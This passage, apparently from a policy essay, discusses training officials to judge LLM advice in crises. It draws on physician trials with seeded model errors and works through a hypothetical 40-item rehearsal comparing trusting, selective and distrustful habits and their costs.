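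*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In this trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors seeded in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

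That is a useful improvement, but the trial's design favored the second opinion. The researchers inserted the mistakes deliberately, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. In real use, the hardest mistakes to catch are those that all the models make, because the traffic light would then be green. The trial shows that an outside check can help when errors are independent, but it can't show how often they are independent in practice.

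### A forty-item rehearsal

A scored rehearsal would show whether training has improved an official's judgment or only made them more suspicious. In an illustrative example, an official works through 40 short items, each with a few reports, a question and a model's advice. The advice is right in 30 items and wrong in 10. In this simplified example, rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right decision, and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one.

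| | Trusting | Selective | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 30 | 29 | 24 | 15 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Right advice rejected | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 31 | 32 | 24 |
| Sensitivity to wrong advice (d′) | 0.99 | 1.68 | 1.28 |

Suppose an official is trusting before a course and selective after it. The official now follows 2 pieces of wrong advice instead of 8, but rejects 6 pieces of right advice instead of 1. The total number of correct decisions rises only from 31 to 32, so a minister who saw only that total would conclude that the course had hardly worked.

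The distrustful official follows wrong advice least often but also makes by far the fewest correct decisions. A course that measured only resistance to bad advice would give this official the highest mark.

The best pattern depends on how much harm each error causes. In the next table, rejecting correct advice counts as one unit of harm, and the harm of following wrong advice varies.

| Harm of following wrong advice | Trusting | Selective | Distrustful |
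|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 81 | 26 | 25 |

The trusting pattern does the least harm if following wrong advice is less than five-sixths as harmful as rejecting right advice. Above that ratio, the selective pattern is best until following wrong advice is more than nine times as harmful, when blanket distrust becomes slightly better. The same official should therefore have different habits for different decisions. For example, following a mistaken recommendation about whether to send an extra reconnaissance flight wastes fuel, while rejecting a correct one could leave the government without information it needs. Following mistaken advice about whether to fire first could start a war.

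The assumption about rejected advice is too generous. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, about a quarter of the people who consulted the adviser and rejected its wrong answer still got the puzzle wrong. If that happened in the rehearsal, the trusting official would average 30.5 correct decisions and the selective one 30, reversing their order. Under the 30-second limit, more than two-thirds of the rejections ended in a wrong answer, partly because running out of time counted as one. Students also reached a wrong solution after following correct guidance in 66 of the 315 student conversations. An instructor should therefore record the final decision separately from whether the official accepted the advice.

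Ten wrong items also give only a rough measure. An official who rejects eight of them might have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The fall from 8 wrong items followed to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity between the trusting and selective patterns could easily be. Pooled results from a whole department would show much more reliably whether the course works.

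Each item needs an answer that an instructor can defend, so "Do these reports support the claim that the reserves have mobilized?" is a better question than "Should we impose sanctions?", which usually has no such answer. Old crises with open archives can provide some of the harder questions, as long as the instructor scores answers against what the evidence supported at the time, not what happened later. The model's training data may include how a famous crisis ended, so the instructor should change the names and dates or write the advice in advance.

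### Rare practice and changing models

Warning crews can drill twice a month, while a minister may attend one exercise a year. The Pakistani physicians had twelve and a half minutes per case, and at that pace 40 items would take more than eight hours. Few ministers will spend that long, and what they learn may have faded by the time they need it. It is more realistic to train the smaller group of staff who put questions to the model and write its answers into briefings. At four items a week, they can finish all 40 in ten weeks. The minister then needs only the habit of asking what the original reports show and who has read them.

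If staff pass on a model's assessment without saying that it came from a model, a minister may take it for the judgment of an experienced analyst. Briefings should state which claims came from a model and which of those a person has checked.

A harder objection is that models change faster than courses. The physicians' trial of 2025 used GPT-4o, and the trial published the following year used ChatGPT-5.1. A course based on the first model's typical mistakes could leave officials looking for errors that the second no longer makes and distrusting it on subjects where it has become reliable. Patriot crews had a similar difficulty when they trained on the failures of 2003 and then met new ones. Trainers should expect to replace the seeded errors with every major change of model. The habits of recording a first judgment, asking neutral questions and opening the sources should last longer, because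 they do not depend on how a particular model fails.

The strongest objection is that better models make errors both rarer and harder to catch. In the rehearsal, a quarter of the advice is wrong. If the trusting and selective officials kept the same habits with a more accurate adviser, being selective would be much harder to justify.

| Share of advice that is wrong | How many times worse following wrong advice must be for the selective pattern to do less harm |
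|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 27.5 |

If 1% of the advice were wrong, the selective official would make about 200 errors in 1,000 cases, nearly all of them rejections of good advice, while the trusting official would make about 41. If the remaining wrong advice were also half as easy for both officials to catch, following wrong advice would have to be 55 times worse than rejecting good advice before the selective approach was better. In most government work it isn't that much worse, so an official with a very accurate adviser should usually follow its advice.

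Before a few decisions, such as firing on another country's forces or telling an ally that an attack has begun, officials should check the original reports however good the model's record is, because an irreversible mistake would do far more harm than one careful check. Trainers can prepare officials before the rehearsal by telling them the model's real error rate and marking which decisions require a check.

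Even a good rehearsal can include only errors that someone has found. If a model makes mistakes too subtle for the ministry's experts to notice, instructors cannot include them in the exercise, and an official who passes the test may still accept them in a crisis.
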